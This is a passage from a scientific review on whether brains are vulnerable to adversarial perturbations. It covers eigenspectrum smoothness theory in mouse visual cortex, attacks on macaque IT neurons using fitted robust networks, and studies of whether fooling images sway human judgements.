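The variance of the nth pair is proportional to n^(−α), where α is the exponent of the eigenspectrum. A larger α means a steeper fall. The nth wave goes up and down n times as θ completes one turn, so its slope is n times its height. Adding up the squared slopes gives the sensitivity of the whole population to a small change in θ:

squared slope = Σ n² × n^(−α) = Σ n^(2−α)

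This sum stays finite, however many waves it includes, only if α is greater than 3.

| Number of waves | Squared slope at α = 2 | At α = 3 | At α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 1.64 |

If the stimuli vary in d independent ways, the number of waves with frequencies up to k grows as k^d. The nth wave then has a frequency of about n^(1/d), and the sum becomes Σ n^(2/d − α). It is finite only if

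α > 1 + 2/d

For natural images d is large, so the limit is close to 1. Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of 40 dimensions for ImageNet, which gives a limit of 1.05. The proof by Stringer and colleagues covers smooth codes in general, not only waves.

The theory predicts steeper eigenspectra for simpler stimuli. Stringer and colleagues tested this with natural images reduced to eight or four dimensions and with striped patterns that differed only in direction.

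| Stimuli | Dimensions (d) | Limit (1 + 2/d) | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | very many | about 1 | about 1.0 |
| Reduced images | 8 | 1.25 | about 1.5 |
| Reduced images | 4 | 1.5 | about 1.65 |
| Striped patterns | 1 | 3 | about 3.5 |

Every exponent is close to its limit, and those for the simpler stimuli are clearly above it. This strongly supports the prediction, because the eigenspectrum of the same neurons changed with the stimuli as the theory requires.

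### Smoothness is not robustness

By the theorem, a steep enough eigenspectrum is necessary for a smooth code but not sufficient. For example, a single neuron might be silent for some pictures and fire at a fixed rate for all the others. Its eigenspectrum has only one value above zero, which is the steepest fall possible, yet an arbitrarily small change to a picture at the boundary between the two groups can switch the neuron on or off.

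The limit also applies only as the number of neurons approaches infinity. A finite set of neurons with smooth responses always has a finite slope, whatever its eigenspectrum. In the wave model with 40-dimensional stimuli, the 10,000 lowest-frequency waves all have squared frequencies between 1 and 3, so moving variance among them can change the average squared slope by at most a factor of three. If the model is a fair guide, the exponent measured in 10,000 neurons is weak evidence of how sensitive those neurons are to small changes.

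The slope can be very steep for some stimuli even when its average is small. Nassar, Sokol and colleagues note in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (2020) that the theory concerns differentiability in the mean-square sense, which averages over stimuli. Suppose the slope is 1 for nearly every picture but 100 for one picture in 10,000. The average squared slope is only about 2, but an attacker who can choose the picture will choose one with a slope of 100.

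The effect of a perturbation also depends on its direction. As with the weighted sum of pixel values, a well-chosen change to a 224 by 224 colour picture could move the activity up to 388 times as far as a random change of the same size, for the same total squared slope. In addition, the eigenspectrum describes responses to the pictures the animal saw. An adversarial perturbation usually produces a picture unlike any of them, and the theorem doesn't limit the slope in directions along which the stimuli never varied.

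Finally, what an animal perceives depends on how later stages read the activity. Tatsukawa and Teramae calculated how precisely an ideal decoder could estimate the stimulus from their model neurons. If S is the squared slope, σ₁ is the size of the noise in the stimulus and σ₀ is the size of the noise in the neurons, then

information = S / (σ₀² + σ₁² S)

As S grows, the information rises towards a limit of 1/σ₁². A steeper response amplifies the signal and the noise in the stimulus equally. A code that violates the smoothness limit is therefore no worse for an ideal decoder, which can rely on the coarse waves and largely ignore the fine ones. The calculation shows that extreme sensitivity in the neurons need not cause errors in the decision. However, it assumes small random noise, so it doesn't show that such a code would withstand an attacker.

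This result removes the original explanation for the 1/n pattern, since a flatter eigenspectrum would be just as informative. Tatsukawa and Teramae propose that the reason is energy, because a flatter eigenspectrum requires more activity. When they subtracted a small penalty for activity, the best exponent was exactly at the smoothness limit. If they are right, cortex could be at the limit because activity takes a lot of energy, rather than because evolution favoured resistance to small changes.

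### Forcing networks to have a 1/n eigenspectrum

Nassar and colleagues tested whether the eigenspectrum itself makes a system robust. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and added a penalty whenever the variances after the tenth component departed from 1/n. A network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units became significantly more robust to both single-step and multi-step gradient attacks, although its training included no perturbed images. Adversarial training and other leading defences of the time worked much better.

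The smoothness limit doesn't readily explain this gain. The penalty spread the network's activity over many more dimensions than ordinary training did, whereas the theory links robustness to fewer dimensions.

In a deeper network with three fully connected hidden layers, a 1/n eigenspectrum in the last hidden layer alone did not improve robustness, but applying the penalty to all three layers did. When the researchers forced the middle layer to have a flat eigenspectrum, the network became less robust, and correcting the last layer's eigenspectrum did not reverse this. In a convolutional network, applying the penalty to the last layer was enough to improve robustness.

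Nassar and colleagues also tried penalising the slope of the loss directly. This protected networks against attacks better than penalising the eigenspectrum did, and the resulting networks did not have 1/n eigenspectra. So a 1/n eigenspectrum is not necessary for robustness, and controlling the slope seems more useful.

Nassar and colleagues set the target exponent to 1 in all their experiments. *Different spectral representations in optimized artificial neural networks and brains* (Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues, 2022) used similar networks but searched over a range of exponents.

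| Network and task | Exponents with the best accuracy on clean images | Exponents with the best robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | about 2 to 3 | about 2 to 3 |
| Convolutional, digits | around 1, without a clear peak | around 1, without a clear peak |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 photographs | below 1 | about 2 to 3 |

The exponent found in mice was therefore not generally the best for robustness. Gerum and colleagues mention other work in which networks trained without such a penalty performed best when their exponents were near 1. They suggest that good training may lead to that value even though forcing a network to have it doesn't improve performance. They also speculate that brains need more dimensions because they handle many tasks. Their networks were small and only classified images, so other exponents might be better for larger or more versatile networks.

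Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, measured how adversarial training changes the eigenspectrum. They analysed recordings from 166 neurons in macaque V1 and found an exponent close to 1, as in mice, though they caution that this is too few neurons to settle its value. They also compared standard and robust versions of two common networks trained on ImageNet. The robust versions had higher exponents at every layer, but these were still far below 1.

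A comparison of 40 networks found a correlation of only 0.36 between a network's exponent and its accuracy under attack, so the exponent accounted for about 13% of the variation in robustness. Even this correlation depended on the statistical method used to pick the layer most like V1. Adversarial training seems to steepen the eigenspectrum of a given design, perhaps by making the network rely less on fine detail, but the exponent is a poor guide to which of two designs is more robust.

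### A break in the mouse eigenspectrum

The measurement in mice has also changed. Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, found that the original method is biased. It takes its directions from noisy activity, so they can differ from those along which the pictures themselves cause the most variance. In simulations based on the mouse recordings, the method made the eigenspectrum look flatter than it was.

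Their alternative makes unbiased estimates of the average of the variances, the average of their squares, the average of their cubes and so on, rather than estimating each variance separately. It then finds the curve that best matches these averages. On the seven original recordings of responses to natural images, it found two slopes where Stringer and colleagues had found one, with an exponent of about 0.5 for the first ten components and about 1.2 for the rest.

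An exponent of 1.2 equals the smoothness limit for stimuli with ten dimensions. Natural images almost certainly have more, so the new estimate places mouse V1 on the smooth side of the limit rather than at its edge. This supports the idea that the code is smooth, but it is evidence against the theory that cortex uses as many dimensions as smoothness allows. Pospisil and Pillow suggest that the shape of the eigenspectrum might instead depend on noise. The most efficient linear code has a flat eigenspectrum when the input has little noise, but it averages over inputs and has a steep eigenspectrum when the input has a lot.

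The correction makes V1 lower-dimensional by one measure and higher-dimensional by another. Capturing 75% of the variance takes 357 components on average, compared with 902 for a 1/n eigenspectrum. But by the participation ratio, which depends mostly on the largest components, V1 has 1.68 times as many dimensions as a 1/n eigenspectrum would, because the variances of its first ten components are more equal. The published version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), describes the code as substantially lower-dimensional than earlier work suggested.

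The first ten components were also much more reliable than single neurons, with an average signal-to-noise ratio 7.7 times as high. A later brain area that reads these components would be well protected against random noise, which differs between neurons and tends to average out. But an adversarial perturbation could push many neurons together, so averaging would not remove its effect.

### Thousands of dimensions in people

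Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, analysed brain scans of people who had each viewed about 10,000 natural scenes. The variance of the brain responses followed a power law from the first component to roughly the ten-thousandth, with no sign that later components stopped carrying information about the pictures. The exponent was about 1.6, but it depends on the statistical method, so it can't be compared directly with the exponents from mice. The scans also have a resolution of only 1.8 millimetres.

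People shared many of these dimensions. After rotating one person's activity space to match another's, the researchers found shared dimensions over at least two orders of magnitude, a range limited by the number of pictures that everyone had seen. Without the rotation, they could detect only about ten. Shared dimensions would make it easier for a perturbation that affects one person to affect others, although nobody has tested this with the scans.

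A similar power law appeared in a frontal region outside the visual system, where responses to the pictures were about ten times weaker. This is hard to explain with a mechanism specific to vision. Gauthaman and colleagues think a simple, general mechanism is probably responsible, and they mention a learning rule that strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. They acknowledge that other distributions with many small components could also fit the data.

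### Does information keep growing with more neurons?

The studies so far concern how activity varies from picture to picture. Activity also varies when the same picture is shown repeatedly, and this noise limits how much information a readout can extract. If the noise shifts the population's activity in the same direction as a real change in the stimulus, recording more neurons doesn't help to tell the two apart. Several studies had concluded that, for this reason, information levels off as the population grows.

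Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, reached the opposite conclusion from recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 V1 neurons in each of five mice. The mice saw stripes tilted at angles between 43 and 47 degrees, and the researchers asked how well a linear readout could distinguish angles above 45 degrees from those below. They used a measure that adds up contributions from every component of the noise:

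information = Σ (signal along component i)² / (noise variance along component i)

In all five mice, the information grew without a limit as the number of neurons increased, and this held after correcting for the limited number of trials. The largest noise components grew in proportion to the number of neurons and partly lined up with the signal, which could in principle have capped the information, but enough of the signal lay along quieter components to prevent this. In one mouse, the information grew roughly as the number of neurons to the power 0.52, so four times as many neurons would carry about twice the information, compared with four times if the neurons were independent.

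Moosavi and colleagues attribute the earlier findings partly to methods that discard the quiet components. When they applied one such method to simulated neurons whose information had no limit, it wrongly showed the information levelling off. Their conclusion about larger populations is an extrapolation, and a real brain can't extract more information than the retina supplies. The mice also viewed the stripes passively, and noise may differ when an animal is attending or moving.

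More information doesn't imply more robustness. The best readout under random noise gives each component a weight equal to its signal divided by its noise variance. Suppose two components carry equal signals but have noise variances of 1 and 0.01. The quiet component then gets 100 times the weight, and a shift of 0.1 along it changes the readout's output as much as a shift of 10 along the noisy one. If an attacker could find a picture that moves activity along the quiet components, this readout would be especially easy to fool. It is unknown whether the brain uses such a readout or whether small changes to a picture can produce the necessary shifts.

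### Is cortical activity compressed?

"Compressed" could mean that activity occupies fewer dimensions than there are neurons. In mouse V1, 357 of about 10,000 components contain three quarters of the variance, so activity is concentrated. But the remaining quarter still carries information about the picture, and the results on noise show that components with little variance can matter a great deal.

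Estimates of the number of dimensions also depend on the experiment and on how researchers define dimensionality. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* notes that the same mouse recordings yield about 1,000 dimensions for 2,800 images but about 30 for 32 images. In the wave model, a single angle determines the response of the whole population, so the responses form a one-dimensional curve, but that curve bends through as many dimensions as there are neurons. An article in The Transmitter argues that reports of low-dimensional and high-dimensional activity need not conflict, because dimensionality has several definitions.

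Compression could also mean that each stage of vision discards dimensions present in the previous one. Gauthaman and colleagues found no sign of this between V1 and V4. The eigenspectra of the two areas were similar and, if anything, slightly flatter in V4.

The kind of compression relevant to adversarial weakness is superposition, which the eigenspectrum can't detect. If five features point to the corners of a regular pentagon and vary independently and equally, activity has the same variance in every direction of the plane, so the eigenspectrum is flat. Two features at right angles can produce the same eigenspectrum without any interference. It is therefore more accurate to describe cortical activity as unevenly spread over many dimensions than as compressed.

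## Can neurons in a monkey's visual cortex be attacked?

An eigenspectrum describes how activity varies on average, so it can miss a single direction in which a small change has a large effect, and an attacker needs only one. Researchers looking for such a direction in a brain have to search with an optimiser while they record from neurons. Guo and colleagues did this in the IT cortex of one monkey and found that its neurons respond to changes that people can barely see. Later experiments shifted the activity of several neurons at once in directions chosen in advance. But none of these monkeys had to report what they saw, so we don't know whether the attacks changed their perception.

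### Six days of attacks on 21 sites

Guo and colleagues recorded from 21 sites. A site is the tip of one electrode, which usually picks up spikes from several neurons around it. They defined the sensitivity of site i to changes in a picture x as the largest change in firing rate that a perturbation of size ε or less can cause:

s_i(x, ε) = max | r_i(x) − r_i(x + δ) |, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

They averaged this over pictures and divided it by the standard deviation of the site's responses to many clean pictures. A value of 1 means the perturbation changes the site's response about as much as its response to a clean picture typically differs from its average. The researchers could calculate the same ratio for units in a network, which let them compare those units with the sites.

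They couldn't compute the maximum for a real neuron, so they attacked a model of the 21 sites and improved the model every day:

1. They took a robust ResNet-50 and connected one of its late layers to 21 outputs, one per site. On the first day, these connections were random.
2. For each site, they ran projected gradient descent on each picture twice, once to raise the predicted response and once to lower it, and kept the perturbation with the larger predicted effect.
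3. They showed the monkey the clean and perturbed pictures in shuffled order, each for 100 milliseconds.
4. They retrained the whole model on the recorded responses and repeated the process the next day with new pictures.

The researchers screened several candidate networks and chose a robust one. Even before any fitting, perturbations generated with this network affected IT neurons more than those generated with the other candidates. It also best predicted the neurons' responses to ordinary pictures.

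Daily refitting made the perturbations more effective. Between the second day and the sixth, the number of recorded responses available for training grew from 20,000 to 100,000, and the measured effect of perturbations of size 1 grew 2.7-fold. These perturbations changed the neurons' responses much more than random noise did, and much more than slightly blending the picture with one from another category. Researchers who had used only such untargeted changes had therefore underestimated how sensitive the neurons are.

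### Why the measurement is a lower bound

The largest effect the researchers measured is a lower bound on the largest possible effect. If their best perturbation changed a site's response by 0.8 standard deviations, the site's true sensitivity is at least 0.8, and they might have found a stronger attack with a better model of the site.

A neuron's response to the same image varies from one showing to the next, so the average size of the difference between two responses is above zero even if the perturbation does nothing. To avoid mistaking this noise for an effect, Guo and colleagues counted a change as positive only if it went in the direction that the previous day's model had predicted, and as negative otherwise. Random differences then cancel on average, and every wrong prediction lowers the estimate.

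The researchers had full access to the network units, so they could run 100 separate attacks on each unit and keep the strongest. In a standard ResNet-50, the attacks changed units' responses by more than ten times their normal variation across pictures. The IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive, but units in two robust networks, trained against perturbations of size 3, were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites.

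The sensitivity estimate for the IT sites is a lower bound, because a better attack on the monkey could only raise it. A higher estimate would widen the sites' gap with the robust units but narrow their gap with the standard ones, so the comparison with robust networks is more secure. The estimate that the neurons are ten times less sensitive than standard units is therefore closer to a maximum.

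To find out whether people notice such changes, the researchers showed 50 online participants two pictures in quick succession and asked whether they were completely identical. With perturbations of size 1, a smaller change than turning one pixel from black to white, participants were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right on 97.4% of the trials with two obviously different pictures, so they were paying attention.

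### Changing what a site prefers

Guo and colleagues also found which of the 1,000 ImageNet categories each site responded to most and least strongly, then perturbed pictures from the weakest category to raise the site's response. One site responded more strongly to pressure gauges than to dogs. After a perturbation of size 2.5, it responded to pictures of dogs as strongly as it had to pictures of gauges.

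The paper gives the perturbation size needed for the average site as slightly over 2.5 in the text but 4.0 in a figure caption. Both are small by the standards of earlier work on IT cortex. At size 10, perturbed pictures from non-preferred categories drove 17 sites to 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for clean pictures from the preferred categories. The perturbed pictures usually didn't look like members of the preferred category.

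Every site responded more as the perturbations grew from size 1 to size 10. The researchers tested three of the sites with 100 pictures each, and this held for most individual pictures. The effect therefore wasn't due to a few unusual neurons or pictures.

The 51% detection rate applies only to perturbations of size 1, so it doesn't show that people would miss the ones that reversed a site's preference. Pilot data in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) suggest that people don't notice perturbations of size 5 either. A perturbation of size 10 may well be visible, even if the image still looks like a dog.

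### Faces that look like another species

Yuan and colleagues had earlier tested much larger changes, and they showed the altered pictures to people as well as monkeys. Their classifiers decoded a picture's category from face-selective neurons in the two macaques. The researchers tried to change the decoded category from human face to monkey face, from monkey face to human face, and from noise pattern to human face.

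The changes had a mean squared error of between 200, which is barely visible, and 800, which is easy to see and corresponds to an L2 norm of about 25 for these grey pictures. For comparison, the closest of 250 monkey faces differed from a typical human face by about 2,800. The researchers compared four kinds of attack:

- Blending the picture with the most similar picture from the target category, either as it was or after stretching and rotating it to fit better.
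- Blending the picture with a translation of it into the target category by CycleGAN, a network that learns to convert one kind of picture into another.
- Attacking 14 standard image-recognition networks at once with gradient descent.
- Attacking a model of the neurons, which they built by fitting a standard ResNet-101 to 22 neurons in one of the monkeys. Some versions aimed for the average pattern of activity that monkey faces evoke, and others tried to excite a single neuron.

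The most successful attacks at the largest change were as follows.

| Direction | Neurons | Human viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | 21% (CycleGAN) | 64% (model of the neurons) |
| Monkey face to human face | 69% (aligned blending) | 77% (aligned blending) |
| Noise to human face | 91% (aligned blending) | 94% (direct blending) |

Several of these figures are less impressive than they look. Success in turning noise into a face is unsurprising, because the blended image contains a face. When the change was from monkey face to human face, blurring the picture or adding noise also changed how the classifiers labeled the neurons' responses, so Yuan and colleagues decline to interpret the 69% figure.

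The step from human face to monkey face was the hardest and is the most informative. Even there, turning the CycleGAN changes upside down didn't reliably reduce their success rate, which was 21% upright and 16% upside down. The attack on the model of the neurons changed the classifiers' answers for 19% of pictures, while upside-down versions of such attacks did so for at most 4%. The 19% is therefore better evidence of a targeted attack than the 21%.

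People had 1.5 seconds to look at each picture and as long as they liked to answer. The attack on the model of the neurons worked on them far more often than blending did, and no untargeted change in this direction worked on more than 14% of pictures. The researchers had fitted this model to monkey neurons without any data from people. Even the versions aimed at one neuron worked on people about half the time, but the researchers had picked that neuron because exciting it in the model produced monkey-like features. An attack on it would add such features to the picture, and other neurons would respond to them too.

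The pictures that changed the monkeys' neural responses also tended to change people's judgements, about as consistently as was possible given how much individuals differed. Large, visible changes can therefore shift IT activity and perception together. These people may not have made a mistake, though, since a human face with enough monkey features added might reasonably be judged to be a monkey.

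### Why attacks on standard networks failed

The attack on the 14 standard networks had almost no effect on the monkeys' neurons in any direction. When used to make noise look like a human face, it succeeded on 0.6% of pictures, close to the 0.4% of clean noise pictures that the classifiers mistook for faces. It was also generally ineffective on people.

The same method made the networks classify half of the human faces as monkey faces at a mean squared error of 2.1, while the best attack on people needed 750. The error was about 360 times as large for people, but because it is a squared measure, the distance between the original and altered images was about 19 times as large. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison exaggerates the difference, since the attack had full access only to the networks.

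These results may show only that standard networks are poor substitutes for brains, rather than that brains resist attack. Yuan and colleagues fitted models to neurons' responses to clean pictures, and those models predicted responses to the altered pictures badly. Guo and colleagues started from a robust network and kept retraining it on the neurons' responses to its own attacks. Their perturbations worked at less than a tenth of the size.

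### Sensitive neurons and stable perception

Guo and colleagues call it an apparent paradox that primate vision seems robust while the neurons it depends on are more sensitive than expected. They suggest that vision may not be robust after all, or that an unknown mechanism corrects the errors, either across the whole population of neurons or in a later brain area.

Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, replied that there is no paradox. Sensitive neurons would be a problem if only a few neurons represented an object's category. If the brain reads the category from a large population, the sensitivity of any one neuron does not matter. They argue that robust single neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system.

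A system can be hard to attack even when its individual neurons are easy to attack. Suppose a later stage averages 100 neurons with equal weights, and each neuron's response normally varies by σ. An attack that shifts one neuron by 3σ moves the average by only 0.03σ. If the neurons vary independently, the average normally varies by 0.1σ, so the attack shifts it by less than a third of its normal variation.

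Now suppose that an attacker shifts all 100 neurons by 0.3σ each. That is well within a neuron's normal variation, but the average also moves by 0.3σ, which is three times its normal variation. This system is easy to attack even though every neuron in it looks robust. The two attacks move the population's activity the same distance (√100 × 0.3σ = 3σ) but in different directions.

The reply shows that the neurons' sensitivity doesn't prove the monkey's vision is fragile, but it doesn't establish that the vision is robust. Lonnqvist and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the perturbations didn't fool the monkey. A perturbation designed for one site may also have changed the responses of many other neurons, and those changes could cancel or add up in a readout. In the networks that Guo and colleagues tested, sensitive units and fragile decisions occurred together, and adversarial training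 reduced both. Sensitive neurons are therefore some, but not strong, evidence of fragile perception.

### Pushing a population in a chosen direction

Averaging protects a readout only if an attacker can't move many neurons along its weights. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tested whether small changes to a picture can push a neural population in a direction the experimenter picks beforehand. They ran six experiments on three macaques, working with about ten IT sites at a time.

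On the first day of each experiment, they recorded responses to more than 10,000 natural pictures, and overnight they fitted a robust ResNet-50 to the sites. They used the model to perturb a new set of pictures and showed these to the monkey the next day. The optimiser had two goals, to move the activity as far as possible in the chosen direction û and to keep other movement within a small budget. If Δ is the change in the activity of n sites, then

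intended effect = Δ · û

side effect = length of the rest of Δ, divided by √(n − 1)

They rescaled the activity so that natural pictures make it vary by 1σ in every direction. The simplest goal was to raise the activity of one site without changing the others. In one population of seven sites, the perturbations raised the activity of three different target sites by 5.4σ, 3.8σ and 3.5σ. One of these targets fired at between 54 and 294 spikes per second for the clean pictures, and at 514 on average for the perturbed ones. The activity of the other sites changed little.

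The harder goal was to raise a combination of up to five sites together. The average intended effect was 2.7 times the normal variation along the chosen direction (2.7σ). This figure already describes a weighted sum of neurons, so averaging over them doesn't reduce it. The intended effect was 2.6 times as large as the side effect. Averaging the changes over many pictures raised this ratio to 4.9, because the side effects varied in direction between pictures and partly cancelled.

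Two details make the control less precise than these ratios suggest. The side effect is an average per dimension, calculated for ten sites by dividing the total by 3. A side effect of about 1σ therefore means that the activity moved about 3σ in unintended directions, slightly further than it moved in the intended direction. Also, in three of the four experiments with combinations of sites, the researchers tested the eight directions that their model rated easiest to reach and only the two it rated hardest, so the average of 2.7σ leans towards easy directions.

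The differences between directions matter more for the debate than the average does. The model predicted that some directions would be much easier to reach than others. Its ranking broadly held in the recordings, although the real effects were smaller than predicted. Lowering activity was harder than raising it. When the researchers allowed no side effects, they found no perturbation that worked in the model, probably because some sites tend to respond together.

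The reply by Lonnqvist and colleagues therefore holds for perception only if small changes to a picture can't easily shift activity along the directions that the brain itself reads. Evolution and learning may have favoured readouts with this property. Gaziv and colleagues note that their perturbations look nearly imperceptible despite the large effects on neurons, and suggest that many states of IT cortex may correspond to much the same percept. If so, most of the change they caused in neural activity was along directions that later stages don't read. But they judged the perturbations by looking at the pictures, and didn't test what anyone perceived.

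IT cortex has about 10 million neurons, so controlling ten sites also doesn't show that an attacker could control a readout of millions. But the attacker may not need to control every neuron, since a readout is a single direction however many neurons contribute to it.

The perturbations also worked in a test that imitated natural viewing. Instead of the usual sequence of unrelated pictures, the researchers showed eight parts of one scene in a row for about 180 milliseconds each, as if the eyes were moving over it. The effects were about as large as with ordinary presentation (2.9σ compared with 3.2σ). However, each part of the scene needed its own perturbation. According to the model, no single perturbation would work on every picture, so doing this to an animal that could look around freely would require computing new perturbations as quickly as its eyes moved.

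### Which networks control neurons best

Both successful attacks relied on robust networks. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether that choice matters. They fitted a standard and a robust ResNet-50 to face-selective sites in two macaques, using 800 natural pictures. The two models predicted responses to other natural pictures about equally well.

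The researchers then used each model to alter ten pictures in 11 steps, from a version that should suppress a site to one that should excite it strongly. They tested the five most reliable sites in each monkey and measured how closely each site's firing followed the intended steps.

| Model | Correlation in monkey 1 | Correlation in monkey 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0.47 | 0.31 |

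The robust model mostly altered the contours of faces, while the standard one altered textures such as hair and fur. The researchers also made pictures for which one model predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Wang (2025) reports in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli* that the neurons followed the robust model's predictions, firing less when only the standard model predicted stronger firing.

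Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports the same result from a larger comparison, which used recordings from five macaques in IT cortex and two earlier areas, V3 and V4, and models built on ten networks. Most of the networks predicted the neurons' responses about equally well, but robust versions of two quite different designs, a ResNet and a vision transformer, were consistently good at controlling the neurons. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes this gap between prediction and control in the group's most recent work (Prince and colleagues, 2026).

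*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can predict brain responses well but control them badly. Natural pictures vary a lot in coarse features and very little in fine ones, so a model can give the fine features badly wrong weights and still predict responses to those pictures well.

Suppose a coarse feature varies by 10 across natural pictures and a fine one by 0.1, and a neuron responds only to the coarse feature, with a weight of 1. A fitted model gets that weight right but wrongly gives the fine feature a weight of 3. On natural pictures, this mistake shifts the model's predictions by about 0.3, while the predictions vary by 10, so their correlation with the real responses is above 0.999. An attacker who follows the model's weights will change the fine feature three times as much as the coarse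 one. For a perturbation of length 1, the model predicts a rise of about 3.2, but the neuron's response rises by only about 0.32.

This would account for the failed attacks on standard networks. It would also explain why Wang and colleagues found that some models that can't control neurons can still predict which pictures made by other models will do so. Those pictures contain little of the fine detail that misleads the models that can't control neurons. It is also consistent with computational results from McNeal and Ratan Murty, who fitted networks to brain scans of four people. Models built on standard networks predicted large changes in brain response after tiny perturbations, and a perturbation designed for one such model often had little effect on another. Models built on robust networks were much more stable. No one was scanned while looking at the perturbed pictures, so this is evidence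 about the models rather than about brains.

The networks that best resist adversarial attack are also the best tools for attacking neurons and, in separate experiments, for changing people's category judgements. But Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that perturbations can transfer between systems that match only in part, so a successful attack doesn't show that a network and a brain draw the same boundaries between categories.

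### The monkeys never had to answer

In all the experiments with perturbed pictures, the monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a small dot. Yuan and colleagues decoded a category from the monkeys' neurons, but their classifier may weight the neurons quite differently from how the monkey's brain does. Only people had to name a category, and they did so for pictures with large changes. Guo and colleagues tested neurons with small changes, and the people who saw those changes only had to say whether two pictures were identical.

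The recordings also cover only a small part of the brain for a short time. The main result on small perturbations comes from 21 sites in one animal, and because each site mixes several neurons, we can't tell how much any single neuron's response changed. Guo et al. and Gaziv et al. both stopped counting spikes 170 milliseconds after a picture appeared, so they would have missed any later correction by other neurons.

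Electrical stimulation can partly make up for the missing behavioural evidence. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) used a model of high-level visual cortex to choose where to stimulate that area in two macaques, to try to influence their behaviour in a visual task. Such experiments can show that activity in the area affects behaviour, but not whether a small change to a picture would have the same effect, because an electrode can force neurons into states that no picture would produce.

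A more direct test would be to train a monkey to report what it sees, estimate from its choices which direction in IT activity it relies on, and then alter pictures to push activity along that direction. If the monkey's answers changed, population coding would not have protected it. If they didn't change even though activity moved as intended, either the estimated direction would be wrong or something after IT cortex would be correcting the error.

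## Do images made to fool machines also sway people?

People can report what they see, so they can supply the judgements that the monkey experiments lacked. Several teams have shown people pictures perturbed to fool artificial networks. The perturbations shift people's choices in the same direction as the networks' answers, but only by a few percentage points, and people still see the original object. Yuan and colleagues got much larger shifts with faces, but they also changed the pictures much more.

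### Guessing a machine's answer

Guessing a network's answer is the easiest test for people to pass. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told online participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess those answers. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", patterns produced by a computer search to make a network confidently name an object that isn't there. For example, a network labelled a round golden blob "bagel". Earlier researchers had described such images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes".

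Participants did better than chance in every experiment. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and calculated how often the average participant agreed with the network.

| Pictures and task | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling images: the network's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling images: the network's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
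| Fooling images: 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Images like television static: find the one that matches a label | 29% | 12.5% |
| Handwritten digits with some altered pixels: nine other digits | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch in one corner: two labels | 73% | 50% |
| Computer models of objects with altered surfaces: two labels | 60% | 50% |

Zhou and Firestone had instead emphasised the share of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance, which was about 90% with 48 labels. But two matches out of 48 were enough to count, and half of the people with exactly one match were counted as well. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would have been counted. None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels agreed with the network on as many as half of the images.

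Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people were making educated guesses from simple cues such as colour. One fooling image contained a fluorescent orange curve, which a network labelled "volcano". If the other options are unrelated objects, people could choose "volcano" from the colour alone. The researchers offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also involve a glowing orange shape. Across ten images, people's agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5% with competing ones, where chance was 25%. The network was more than 99% confident in its label even though it could also have chosen these alternatives.

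People's agreement with the network also depended on the image. A separate group picked the most and least convincing of five fooling images for each label. Agreement was well above chance for the most convincing images and below chance for the least, though the network was equally confident about both. With newly generated static-like images, agreement was at chance, and no single image did better. Even images that fooled at least nine of ten networks produced below-chance agreement when the alternative labels were competitive.

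Firestone, who reviewed the paper by Dujmović and colleagues, objected that they had chosen alternatives that looked right to them and then found that other people agreed. He pointed out that 28.5% is still reliably above chance, and that he and Zhou had set out only to refute the claim that the images were totally unrecognisable. Dujmović and colleagues replied that Zhou and Firestone had gone further in the original paper, describing agreement as "surprisingly universal" and arguing that it didn't depend on superficial features.

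Both sides accept that people were making educated guesses. The experiments with competing labels show that a fooling image doesn't single out one object for people as it does for a network. People and networks may still have something in common, because both can use a colour or texture that narrows down the options. Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing, as when a cloud looks like a dog but nobody takes it for one.

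A forced choice can't separate recognition from lucky guesses, because people must answer even when they recognise nothing. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) adds a "Cannot tell" button to the list of labels, which helps to separate the two.

Most of these pictures are also poor tests of whether people are sensitive to small perturbations, because they either contain no real object or are obviously altered. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could detect anything in subtly altered images. In a well-known example, a tiny change makes a network label a panda "gibbon", and they didn't expect people to see a gibbon in that picture even in a forced choice.

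### A glimpse of an altered photograph

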